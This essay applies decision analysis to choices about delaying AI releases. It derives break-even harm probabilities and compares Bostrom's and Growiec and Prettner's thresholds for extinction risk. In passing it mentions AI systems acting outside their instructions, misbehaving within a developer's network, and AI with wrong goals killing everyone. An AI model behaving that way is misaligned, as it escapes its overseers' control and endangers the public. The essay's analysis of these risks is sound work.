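# How forecast uncertainty should bear on decisions to delay an AI deployment

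## The decision to delay and the forecasts behind it

A developer that has finished training an AI system can release it to everyone, release it to a limited group, or hold it back. A regulator with power over the release faces much the same choice. An early release brings the benefits and revenue sooner, but it also exposes people to any harm the system may do, such as helping criminals break into computer networks or acting outside its instructions. Nobody knows beforehand how likely that harm is. The decision-maker has at best forecasts, which are often rough and sometimes contradict one another.

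Better forecasts may take a long time to arrive. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, describes a dilemma for policymakers. People understand the key risks of AI poorly, so premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, while slow ones could mean tolerating a high level of risk. He thinks a mature understanding could easily take decades. Karnofsky is writing about safety practices, which he wants companies to adopt in rough form and revise often, but a single release presents the same dilemma, and someone has to decide now with the forecasts available. Decision analysis offers a way to make that decision with the forecasts and the stakes written down.

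### What a developer can delay

Unless qualified, "delay" means holding back a system that the developer could release now, either for a stated time or until it meets a stated condition. Developers usually delay only the public release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The developer's own staff may still use a model during such a delay, so the delay protects a good deal against misuse by outsiders but very little against a system that misbehaves inside the company's own network.

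A developer can delay internal use to address misbehaviour of that sort. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using newly trained models to research their successors (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A developer can also delay training. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait longer if safety progress fell short (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

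Delaying the release of a finished model gives testers time to examine it. If the delay comes before training, there is no model to test, so the developer spends the time on staff, security and safeguards, and has to base its forecast of harm on earlier models.

In a staged release, developers give a system to a small group first and widen access as evidence comes in. Most of the public waits while developers learn from the first users how the system behaves outside the laboratory. Those users also bear the early risk, and a sufficiently dangerous system could do serious damage in the hands of only a few of them.

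### Forecasts that depend on the choice

A developer deciding whether to delay a release needs conditional forecasts, which estimate the chance of harm if it releases now and the chance if it waits, for example, three months. An unconditional forecast, such as a 3% chance that criminals use the model to shut down a power grid within a year, combines cases in which the developer releases now with cases in which it waits, so it doesn't show how much a delay would change the risk.

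A worked case by Owen and Engle, in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), shows how analysts obtain such forecasts from people who are reluctant to give them. Loftus, a hypothetical company modelled on a real one, had to decide in 1967 whether to leave the asbestos insulation in its plant alone, repair it, replace it, or postpone the work and redesign after five years. The industrial hygienist who knew the plant best did not want to name any figure, but eventually put the chance of significant exposure within five years at about 10% if the company did nothing, and the chance of a significant release of fibres at 5% if it made repairs. The analyst then checked the exposure figures another way, by consulting a materials scientist and the plant's operating staff, and the results supported them.

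The analysis used these and other inputs to calculate the expected number of lung cancer deaths among 2,000 workers as 0.143 per year of exposure if the company did nothing and 0.078 after repairs. Repairs would remove about 45% of the expected harm. For an AI release, the corresponding quantity is the effectiveness of delay, r, which is the share of the expected harm that the delay would remove. It is close to zero if the developer does nothing useful with the time. It may also be close to zero if a competitor releases an equally capable system in the meantime that causes the same harm.

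Conditional forecasts can understate the risk of a release. A forecaster asked how likely harm is "if the company releases" may assume that the company would release only after reassuring tests, and so give a low probability. That estimate is reasonable for cases where companies choose to release, but it is a poor guide for a company that has not yet run the tests and wants to know what its own release would cause.

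### A worked release decision

Suppose a developer has a finished model and is considering a three-month delay. The case and its figures are fictitious. The delay would cost C = $100 million. The release might cause a serious harm that would cost L = $10 billion. The developer could fix only some of the model's weaknesses in three months, so the delay would remove r = 50% of the expected harm.

The developer sees an 80% chance that the probability of harm from releasing the model is 0.5% and a 20% chance that it is 12%. The mean is 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 12% = 2.8%. Two outside groups of forecasters estimate the probability of harm from the same release at 0.1% and 5%.

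Expected loss is the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. With p for the probability of harm if the developer releases now, the two options compare as follows:

Release now: p × L

Delay: C + (1 − r) × p × L

At the developer's mean of 2.8%, releasing now has an expected loss of $280 million. Delaying is certain to cost $100 million but halves the expected harm to $140 million, for a total expected loss of $240 million. Delaying is therefore better by $40 million, which is small compared with either total.

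| Forecast | Probability of harm | Expected loss, release now | Expected loss, delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside group | 0.1% | $10m | $105m |
| Developer (mean) | 2.8% | $280m | $240m |
| Second outside group | 5% | $500m | $350m |

The developer should release if it uses the first group's forecast and wait if it uses the second group's. The break-even probability, p*, at which releasing and waiting have the same expected loss, is between 0.1% and 2.8%.

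Comparing expected losses in dollars assumes that a 1% chance of losing $10 billion is as bad as losing $100 million for certain. For a company that a $10 billion loss would bankrupt, the 1% chance may well be worse. *Decision Analysis in Management Science* (2022) describes a normative branch of decision analysis that starts from axioms of rational choice and uses the expected utility model of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In that model, each outcome gets a number for how good or bad the decision-maker considers it, and the probabilities weight those numbers instead of dollar amounts. Comparing dollars is simpler, and it is adequate when the decision-maker could absorb the loss.

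A harder objection is that much of the $10 billion would fall on people who had no say in the release. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of the field, argued in a 1980 essay in the same collection as the asbestos case that only the person at risk, or an agent that person has designated, may ethically use such methods to weigh risks to life. He also held that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent. He wanted society to set a ceiling on the risk of death that one party could impose, and courts to forbid anything above it unless the party imposing the risk could show insurance for the damages. On that view, the release should be checked against the ceiling before anyone compares $280 million with $240 million. A regulator perhaps has a better claim than a developer to be the public's agent, though few of the people at risk have designated either.

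### Four uncertainties

"Uncertainty" means four different things in this case, and a decision-maker who doesn't distinguish them is likely to ask for the wrong remedy.

The event itself involves chance. Even if everyone agreed that the probability of harm was exactly 12%, they still would not know whether the harm would happen. At Loftus, the insulation might shed its fibres or stay intact for years.

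The developer is also unsure which probability is right, so it splits its forecast between 0.5% and 12%. The Loftus experts did something similar for the relation between dose and disease, drawing one curve on which any exposure does some harm and a second on which exposure below a threshold does none. If research then under way failed to confirm the threshold, they would give the first curve a 90% probability and the second 10%. When the developer must decide without learning more, only the mean matters, so a flat 2.8% gives the same $280 million as the split forecast. The split matters when a test could show which of the two figures is right before the developer commits.

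Forecasts from different groups are harder to combine than one group's own. The developer can weight its own two figures at 80 and 20, but nobody has settled how to weight the outside groups' estimates, which differ by a factor of 50. Some disagreements can be resolved by talking. A toxicologist whom Loftus had hired as a consultant disagreed with the head of the company's own toxicology laboratory, and the analyst brought them together. They found that they remembered one piece of research on the body's defences differently, and once they had reviewed the literature, their estimates matched. If the two groups in the release case still estimated 0.1% and 5% after such a meeting, the probability of harm would be contested, meaning that informed people still disagree about it after sharing their evidence.

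The last source of uncertainty is the size of the consequences. The $10 billion is an average, so the expected loss would be the same if the harm were equally likely to cost $5 billion or $15 billion. The range can still sway people, as it did at Loftus. The most likely result of leaving the insulation alone was no cancer cases, but there was a 5% chance of more than 20 and a possibility of as many as 100. Management found 100 cases unacceptable and replaced all the insulation, which was the most expensive option at $5 million. The company's lawyers had advised against putting an explicit dollar value on the deaths, for fear of liability. An AI developer that writes down a figure for L may well get the same advice.

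Critics of this kind of analysis often say that the uncertainty is too great to quantify. Owen and Engle reply that the analysis is necessary because information is lacking, since the judgement of experienced staff is then the best evidence available. This seems right, because people can criticize a guess only once it is stated. But the reply does not show that the guesses are any good, and the early practitioners had reason to worry that they were not.

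### Where decision analysis came from

Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls teaching statistics at Columbia in the 1950s among colleagues who accepted only probabilities that described long-run frequencies. He came to think this approach was of little use for making decisions. At Harvard, he and his colleague Robert Schlaifer later collected judgemental probabilities from working experts, many of them engineers and marketing specialists at DuPont and Ford. The experts cooperated readily, but their ranges were too narrow. Intervals that should have contained the true value half the time contained it about a third of the time. Raiffa answers the objection that nobody should build on such judgements by quoting the statistician Jimmy Savage: "Better to construct a building on shifting sands than on a void."

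Raiffa drew decisions for his business students as trees with four moves. In such a tree for an AI release, the developer chooses which tests to run, sees the results, releases or delays the system, and then learns how harmful it was. The second and fourth moves depend on chance, so the tree includes probabilities for their possible outcomes.

Howard, who spent most of his career at Stanford, reached the same position in a different way. According to INFORMS's *Engineering Good Decisions* (2026), a participant in a seminar for General Electric executives asked him whether his teaching could help with a decision about nuclear waste. Howard said "Of course" and spent the night wondering how. He later coined the term "decision analysis" for the link between theory and practice. Howard and Matheson date the term to 1963. Raiffa taught a course under that name from 1964 and learned only much later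 that Howard had adopted it independently; he credits Howard with the first published paper to use it, in 1966. Howard held that a probability expresses what a person knows and need not be a frequency. AI forecasting depends on that view, because a model that has never been released has no past releases to count.

### Good decisions and bad outcomes

Howard also insisted on distinguishing the quality of a decision from that of its result. In the definition quoted in Training magazine's *The Art and Science of Making a Good Decision*, a good decision is logical given the uncertainties, values and preferences of the person making it, while a good outcome is profitable or otherwise highly valued. The Decision Education Foundation's *Decision Chain* gives the example of someone who drives for a year without insurance and has no accident, which is a bad decision with a good outcome. Judging decisions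 by their results is called outcome bias. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) contrasts it with the approach of experienced poker players, who stick to the play with the best odds even though it often loses the hand.

Rare harms make the bias worse. In the release case, at the developer's own forecast of a 2.8% chance of harm, releasing now would end without harm about 97 times in 100. An observer judging by results would nearly always approve of the release, although the delay had the lower expected loss. The same observer might condemn a sensible delay if harm followed it, since half the expected harm remains after the delay. Poker players can learn from results over thousands of hands, but a developer makes only a few major releases, so outsiders can judge it mainly by the forecasts and costs it wrote down beforehand.

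In the summer of 2022, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held back the company's first model, the chatbot Claude, for more internal safety testing, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and a race began anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected the delay had been the right thing to do, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Whether it was right depends on how likely a rival's launch looked in the summer of 2022 and how much harm he could then reasonably expect the delay to prevent, not on ChatGPT's later success.

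## The probability of harm at which delay pays

The break-even probability follows from the two expected losses in the worked case, pL for releasing now and C + (1 − r)pL for delaying. Delay is better when

pL > C + (1 − r)pL

Subtracting (1 − r)pL from both sides leaves rpL > C, which means that the expected harm the delay prevents must exceed the cost of the delay. Dividing by rL gives the rule:

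Delay if p > p*, where p* = C / (rL)

With C at $100 million, r at 50% and L at $10 billion, p* is $100 million divided by $5 billion, or 2%. At exactly 2%, releasing now has an expected loss of $200 million, while delaying costs $100 million and leaves $100 million in expected harm. Each percentage point above 2% adds $50 million to the advantage of delaying, so at the developer's forecast of 2.8%, delaying was better by $40 million.

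The threshold p* does not depend on the forecast, so a developer can calculate it before asking anyone for a probability. After that, the developer needs to know only whether the probability of harm is above or below 2%, which is easier to judge than the exact probability. Sometimes no forecast could justify a delay. For example, if three months of work removed less than 1% of the expected harm, p* would be above 100%.

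### Weather forecasts and medical treatment

Meteorologists worked out this rule for people who must decide whether to protect crops, flights or building sites against bad weather. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, takes it from a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier. They showed that someone who faces the same choice repeatedly has the lowest long-run expense by protecting whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss without it. *Decisions, decisions…!*, by Palmer and Richardson, gives the example of precautions that cost a tenth of the loss, in which case the user should act whenever the forecast probability of bad weather exceeds 10%.

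The simple ratio C/L assumes that protection prevents the whole loss. In *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001) instead split the loss into a part the user can protect against and a part nothing can prevent. The user bears the second part whether or not they act, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the threshold becomes C divided by the protectable loss. In the release case, the protectable loss is rL, or $5 billion, which gives 2% again.

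Zhu and colleagues cite the meteorologist Murphy for the condition that forecasts must be reliable, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. Weather services can check their forecasts against past outcomes and correct them. If an event happens only 40% of the time when half of a service's computer runs predict it, the service can forecast 40%. An AI developer has no comparable record, and a similar error could reverse its decision. If harms that its forecasters gave a 2.8% chance happened only half as often, the right figure would be 1.4% and the developer should release.

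The rule minimizes expense over a long run of decisions, but some users may not survive early losses. Carter describes a strategy in which operators with little capital protect even when the forecast probability is below C/L, to avoid a ruinous run of losses. He calls the opposite strategy, protecting only when the probability is well above C/L, "extremely hazardous" and says it is seldom used. A developer that could not survive a $10 billion loss therefore has some reason to wait even when its forecast probability of harm is a little under 2%.

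Medicine has a version of the same rule. In 1975 Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's answer as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. Delaying the release corresponds to treating the patient. Delaying a model that would have done no harm wastes $100 million, which is H. Delaying one that would have done harm saves $5 billion on average at a cost of $100 million, so B is $4.9 billion. B/H is then 49, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 49), or 2%.

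How probable a disease must be before doctors treat it varies widely with the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* gives the example that clinicians may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they give chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. A three-month delay does 1% as much harm as it guards against, so its threshold is closer to the one for treating malaria.

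The method's record in medicine also gives some reason for caution. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, clinicians have not used the threshold model widely, partly because the calculated thresholds looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on the best way to determine a treatment threshold, despite several attempts. Nearly all the difficulty lies in estimating the formula's inputs, which doctors can at least do from trials on many patients.

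### What belongs in C, L and r

C should include everything that anyone loses because the system arrives three months later. A developer will notice its own lost revenue, but it may overlook the losses to users who would have worked faster, or to network defenders who would have used the model to find weaknesses before criminals did. If the $100 million estimate of C omitted another $100 million of such benefits, the threshold would be 4%, and the developer's forecast of 2.8% would favour release.

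Some of what a developer loses by delaying goes to its competitors. Part of the billions that Anthropic probably lost by holding back Claude in 2022 presumably went to OpenAI, and a regulator acting for the public would not count that part as a cost of the delay. The C that a company reports to a regulator may therefore be too high in this respect, though it may be too low in another.

L is the average cost of the harm if it happens. An analyst can easily multiply by the probability twice, for instance by averaging the damage across all releases, including the harmless ones, and then multiplying by p. In the worked case, this would reduce an expected harm of $280 million to about $8 million. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a similar double counting in medicine, where the outcome that a treatment should prevent sometimes also defines the disease. They also add a weight to the formula for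 patients who mind the harms of treatment more or less than those of the disease. A regulator could do the same. If it considered a dollar of injury to the public twice as bad as a dollar of delay, its threshold would be 1%.

The effectiveness of delay, r, falls as a rival's release becomes more likely. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous system in the meantime and cause the same harm anyway. The delay then removes only 25% of the expected harm, and the threshold rises to 4%. If the rival waited because the developer did, the delay would also prevent some of the harm from the rival's system, and the threshold would fall. A developer that cites competition as a reason to release is in effect claiming that r is low, and should be able to say which rival it has in mind and how soon that rival could release.

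### Private and social thresholds

So far the calculation has counted costs and harms no matter who bears them. A company deciding for itself may count only its own. Suppose the developer bears the whole $100 million cost of the delay but would pay for only a tenth of the harm, because most victims could not sue or because the company would go bankrupt after paying $1 billion. Its private threshold is $100 million divided by 50% of $1 billion, or 20%. At its own forecast of 2.8%, the expected losses divide as follows:

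| Who bears the loss | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $28m | $114m |
| Everyone else | $252m | $126m |
| Total | $280m | $240m |

The developer saves $86 million by releasing, and everyone else loses $126 million. When the probability of harm is between 2% and 20%, the developer does better by releasing, but the public does better if it waits. The second outside group's forecast of 5% falls in that range too, so the developer could accept this more alarming forecast and still do better by releasing.

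The private threshold equals p* multiplied by the decision-maker's share of C and divided by its share of the harm, so changing either share moves the threshold. To make this developer wait when the probability of harm is 2.8%, a liability law would have to make it pay for at least 71% of the harm, which it may be unable to afford. Alternatively, somebody could compensate it for $86 million of the cost of waiting.

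By the same formula, regulators may err in the other direction. The public may blame an official for a harmful release but rarely notices the benefits lost when a system arrives late. An official who felt all of the harm but only a tenth of the loss from delay would have a private threshold of 0.2%, and many of the resulting delays would do more harm than good.

A company can also benefit from a delay that does not help the public. If a rival's system is certain to cause the same harm, delaying won't prevent the harm, but the company will avoid being sued for it.

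### When the loss is everyone's life

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some losses, such as deaths, cannot always be expressed in dollars. This is hardest when the possible harm is human extinction, a risk that some researchers attach to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) measures the stakes in years of life instead. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will die before long without the operation. About 170,000 people already die every day. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the one critics have made with Russian roulette.

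His simplest model, the go/no-go model, compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, medicine might hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

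(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. That figure comes from the break-even rule, C/(rL), with C and L measured in years. Never launching removes all of the risk, so r is 1. Each person loses 1,360 years if the launch never happens, so C is 1,360. A failed launch leaves each person 1,400 years worse off than a successful one, so L is 1,400. C/(rL) is then 1,360/1,400, or about 97%.

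The threshold is much lower if success brings less benefit. If superintelligence left ageing untreated and extended life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, C would be 20 and L would be 60, so the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom also allows for life being better after superintelligence. If each year then were worth twice as much as a year now, the threshold would rise from 33% to 67%.

The go/no-go model gives every extra year of life the same value. This implies that a coin flip between doubling one's remaining life and dying at once is worth as much as declining the flip, and Bostrom grants that few people would take it. In later models he makes each additional year count for less, at a rate typical of health economics research. Using that rate in the go/no-go model lowers the two thresholds only to about 93% and 26%, so his conclusion does not depend much on the assumption of equal value.

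The 97% threshold for giving up superintelligence depends heavily on the choice being between now and never. Someone who accepts it may still want a delay at a far lower probability of disaster. During a three-month delay, about 15 million people, or roughly 0.2% of humanity, would die who might otherwise have lived to benefit. If the delay halved the risk of disaster, it would break even when the initial risk was about 0.4%. Bostrom's own models of how long to wait often favour a short pause before full deployment.

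### Counting future generations

Bostrom had made a much more cautious argument in 2003, when he counted everyone who might ever live. An existential catastrophe, one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, would also prevent all the lives that could have followed. Any delay people could realistically bring about would last years or decades, while galaxies last billions of years. If civilization could flourish for a billion years, reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, or 1% of that time.

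In the break-even rule, L is now enormous while C is still small. If a ten-year delay halved the risk, C would be 10 years and rL would be 500 million years, so p* would be 1 in 50 million. This applies only to a temporary delay. Giving up the technology forever might forfeit most of the same future, which would make C nearly as large as L.

The two arguments are compatible. In 2003 Bostrom observed that someone who cared only about existing people would have to balance speed against safety, because those people might die of old age before the benefits arrived. His 2026 paper works out that balance and leaves the view that also counts future people for later work. The disagreement between a threshold near 97% and one near zero is therefore mostly about whose lives count and whether the alternative to deployment is a delay or a ban, and better forecasts of the danger would not settle either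 question.

A threshold of 1 in 50 million also has little practical use. Nobody can tell whether the probability of an unprecedented event is above or below a figure that small, so anyone following the rule would accept almost any delay that did some good, almost regardless of what was lost by waiting.

### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to derive a threshold from people's attitudes to ordinary risks. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) models a benevolent planner who must decide whether to develop AI that can do all valuable work better than people. ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will wipe out humanity.) Without such AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. With it, AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. If the AI has the wrong goals, everyone dies at once; otherwise, consumption grows by 30% a year in the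 paper's optimistic case. The planner discounts future welfare at 3% a year.

The break-even probability is one minus the value of the future without the AI divided by the value of the future if all goes well, which is also the form of Bostrom's calculation. It turns almost entirely on risk aversion, a number for how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction |
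|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are, and the future with AI is worth nearly twice the future without it. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling. At 1.5 the future without AI already has 99.7% of the value of the future with it, so the planner would be risking everything for the last 0.3%. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, because most estimates from individual behaviour are above 1. (One passage of their paper gives the 0.28% as 0.0028%, but their table and their discussion agree on the higher figure.)

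Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much the planner would pay to remove the risk if nobody could stop the AI from being built. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and with risk aversion at only 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever. At 30% growth, however, consumption recovers from a cut of that size in about seven years, so the planner would always be about seven years behind the consumption path without the cut. This suggests that such a planner would accept a delay of several years to eliminate a 10% risk. Even for a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later, the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption a year. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

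Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% and Bostrom's 97% both come from comparing AI with no AI, but they differ largely because the two analyses assume different benefits from success. In Growiec and Prettner's analysis, the benefit is more consumption, which is worth little to people who already have plenty, whereas people in Bostrom's gain centuries of life. Bostrom cites work by the economist Chad Jones in which the tolerable risk rises greatly if AI also reduces mortality. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would favour the gamble, but they doubt that AI would clearly reduce other dangers, since it could also help to design pathogens.

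Neither threshold is well established. The 1,400 years are an assumption about future medicine. The risk aversion of 1.5 comes largely from how people treat their own income over time, and Growiec and Prettner warn that it may be weak evidence of how humanity should treat its extinction. If the true value were 1, their threshold would be 160 times higher.

### A risk to everyone or certain death for most

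Bostrom allows the probability of disaster in his model to be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader of the paper objected that two different deals are then equivalent in the go/no-go model. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, the launch is certain to kill 97% of people, and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second deal abhorrent, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the survivors in the second could have descendants. The reader concluded that a model in which either deal is acceptable is a poor guide to what anyone should do.

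Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he had not called a 97% risk acceptable. He had added more complicated models because the first one ignores the distribution of gains and losses and the diminishing value of extra years. He also suggested that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that letting technology proceed is not, even if the consequences were the same. A lottery also gives people equal chances but very unequal results, which some egalitarians object to. The reader answered that in the later models, too, the launch happens with some risk remaining, and that the same comparison applies to that risk.

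Bostrom is right about what his model claims, but the reader has found a real gap in it. Adding up each person's life expectancy gives the same total whether people die separately or all together. Growiec and Prettner give a reason to think this difference matters, which is that reproduction can replace individuals who die but cannot restore humanity after extinction. A person may therefore accept a risk of death that humanity should refuse. On that reasoning, society's break-even probability should be lower than the one most of its members would choose for themselves.

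Those members would not agree on a figure either. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner. If success added 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left would break even at a 67% probability of harm, and someone with 60 years left at 25%. In practice, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies may make the decision, and Growiec and Prettner think these people's careers suggest an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. If so, their thresholds would be higher than most people's, even if they bore their full share of the harm.

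## Which uncertainties can change the decision

The 2% threshold in the release case depends on three estimates: the cost of the delay, the cost of the harm, and the share of the expected harm that three months of work would remove. Any of these could be wrong, as could the developer's forecast of 2.8%, but many errors would not change the developer's decision. To find the errors that would, analysts use sensitivity analysis, which means varying the inputs to see when the decision changes.

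### One input at a time

In a one-way analysis, the analyst varies one input across its plausible range and holds the others fixed. Suppose the developer's staff think the delay could cost $50 million to $300 million, the harm could cost $2 billion to $50 billion, and the delay could remove 25% to 80% of the expected harm. The last column of the table shows how much better delaying is than releasing when the forecast is 2.8%. A negative figure means that releasing is better.

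| Input | Range | Break-even probability | Advantage of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the delay (C) | $50m to $300m | 1% to 6% | $90m to −$160m |
| Cost of the harm (L) | $2bn to $50bn | 10% to 0.4% | −$72m to $600m |
| Effectiveness of delay (r) | 25% to 80% | 4% to 1.25% | −$30m to $124m |

All three ranges contain a point at which the decision changes, so the developer can't ignore any of them. The cost of the harm moves the threshold most, largely because its range is the widest. The top of that range is 25 times the bottom, compared with about three times for r. A 10% error in L has the same effect on p* as a 10% error in r. An overconfident analyst who gives an input too narrow a range will therefore conclude that the input doesn't matter. Raiffa's experts, whose ranges were too narrow even in their own fields, would often have made this mistake.

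A one-way analysis sometimes shows that an input hardly matters. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deployment-Specific Benefit and Harm in Clinical Artificial Intelligence*, studied a correction to software that searches clinical records. The correction improves some systems and makes others worse, and deploying it everywhere is worthwhile only if the probability that it helps is above 50%. Setting the cost of deployment to zero moved this threshold by less than 0.003 percentage points, so nobody needs a better estimate of the cost. Changing a technical setting of the correction moved the threshold between 32% and 70%. A hospital would still have trouble using the result, because nobody had tried the correction on any of the 55 published systems that Mikkelsen reviewed, so the probability that it helps was unknown.

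### Several inputs at once

One-way analysis misses the combined effect of errors in several inputs. If the delay costs $50 million, the harm would cost $50 billion and the delay removes 80% of it, p* is 0.125%. With all three inputs at the opposite ends of their ranges, p* is 60%. The developer's forecast of 2.8% and the second outside group's 5% both fall between these values, so neither forecast is enough to decide whether to delay without some view of the costs.

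The first outside group's forecast of 0.1% is below the lowest threshold, so a developer that accepted it should release for every combination of costs in the table. The developer would gain nothing by refining the cost estimates, and the only further work worth doing is to check whether the forecast is right.

The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their worst together unless something connects them. Competition could connect two of them. If a rival is about to release a similar system, the developer loses more customers by waiting and the delay prevents less harm. If C is $300 million, r is 25% and the harm still costs $10 billion, p* is 12%. Varying C and r separately would never have given a threshold above 6%.

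A probabilistic sensitivity analysis gives every input a probability distribution and works out the decision for many combinations. Suppose, for simplicity, that each input in the table takes one of its two extreme values, with chances that keep its average at the original estimate:

- The delay costs $50 million with a probability of 80%, and otherwise $300 million.
- The harm costs $2 billion with a probability of five in six, and otherwise $50 billion.
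- The delay removes 25% of the harm with a probability of six in eleven, and otherwise 80%.

The probability of harm is 0.5% or 12%, as before, and the four inputs are independent. The inputs have 16 possible combinations, few enough to work out by hand. With more inputs or continuous ranges, analysts use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws thousands of combinations at random.

Releasing now is better in combinations with a total probability of 73%, but delaying still has the lower expected loss, by the same $40 million as before. There is a 1 in 30 chance that harm is both likely and very costly, in which case delaying saves $2.9 billion on average. This adds $97 million to the expected advantage of delay, and all the other combinations together subtract $57 million. An analyst who reported only the 73% figure would be accurate but would mislead the developer about which option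 is better.

### The mean and the median

The same conflict appears in the developer's forecast alone. Its mean of 2.8% is above the 2% threshold, but its median of 0.5% is below it. At the median, the expected loss is $50 million from releasing now and $125 million from delaying, so releasing now is better by $75 million.

The mean is the right figure for a single choice with fixed losses. If the developer releases now, its expected loss is

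0.8 × 0.5% × L + 0.2 × 12% × L = 2.8% × L

Since L is the same in both cases, it factors out of the sum, which then depends on the mean of the two probabilities but not on the spread between them. The same is true for delay, where the multiplier is (1 − r)L.

Suppose 1,000 developers are in the same position, of whom 800 have a model with a 0.5% probability of harm and 200 have one with a 12% probability. None of them can tell which kind they have. If all release now, the safer models will cause about 4 harms and the more dangerous ones 24, for a total loss of $280 billion. If all wait, they will spend $100 billion and prevent 14 harms worth $140 billion. If they followed a rule based on the median, all would release now, at a cost of $40 billion more than waiting.

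The median and mean often differ widely in forecasts of AI risk. In a survey cited by *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. This spread is between people rather than within one person's forecast, so using the mean also requires deciding how to combine forecasters.

Published risk estimates often report only the median. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, using a model with six inputs, such as the number of people able to make a virus and the share who would try. He supposes that AI enables a further 10% of science and engineering graduates to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps attackers plan. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the annual probability of such an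 epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%.

Righetti puts the resulting toll at 14,000 expected deaths a year, the median across the simulation's runs, with a 90% range from 1,200 to 305,000. If the results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the range roughly suggests, the mean is about four times as high, or nearly 60,000. A regulator that calculated expected loss from the median could therefore understate the harm by a factor of four.

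### The claim that means mislead

Bates argues the opposite in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropy whose central estimate of the risk was 15%. Bates writes that "means are misleading" when a forecast multiplies several probabilities that are each uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

Bates started from a model by Carlsmith that breaks an AI catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen. Forty-two people interested in AI risk gave a probability for each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or more.

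A single low answer greatly reduces the result of such a chain. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1%, and adding a sixth step can't raise that, even if the step is certain. Bates summarized the 5,000 results with a geometric mean, which gives high values much less weight than an ordinary average does, and obtained a risk of 1.6%. Bates put the ordinary average at perhaps 15%, and even 10% would be about six times the headline figure.

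The low headline figure comes from the choice of average. The random draws cannot have caused the difference, because when the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, however uncertain each step is. Applied to the developer's forecast, a geometric mean gives a little under 1%, and the developer would release. An insurer who priced the risk that way would charge less than $100 million for a policy with an expected payout of $280 million.

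Bates took the method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why people have found no alien civilizations. The essay illustrates their point with a borrowed example in which God tosses a coin and creates either 10 billion civilizations or none. The mean is 5 billion, yet nobody should be surprised to find no civilizations. The mean is misleading here because people want to know whether any civilizations exist, and they can't learn that from the average number. In a forecast of AI risk, however, the uncertain quantity is already a probability. If a coin toss decided whether a catastrophe was certain or impossible, the probability of catastrophe would be 50%, and anyone who had to act before seeing the coin should use that figure.

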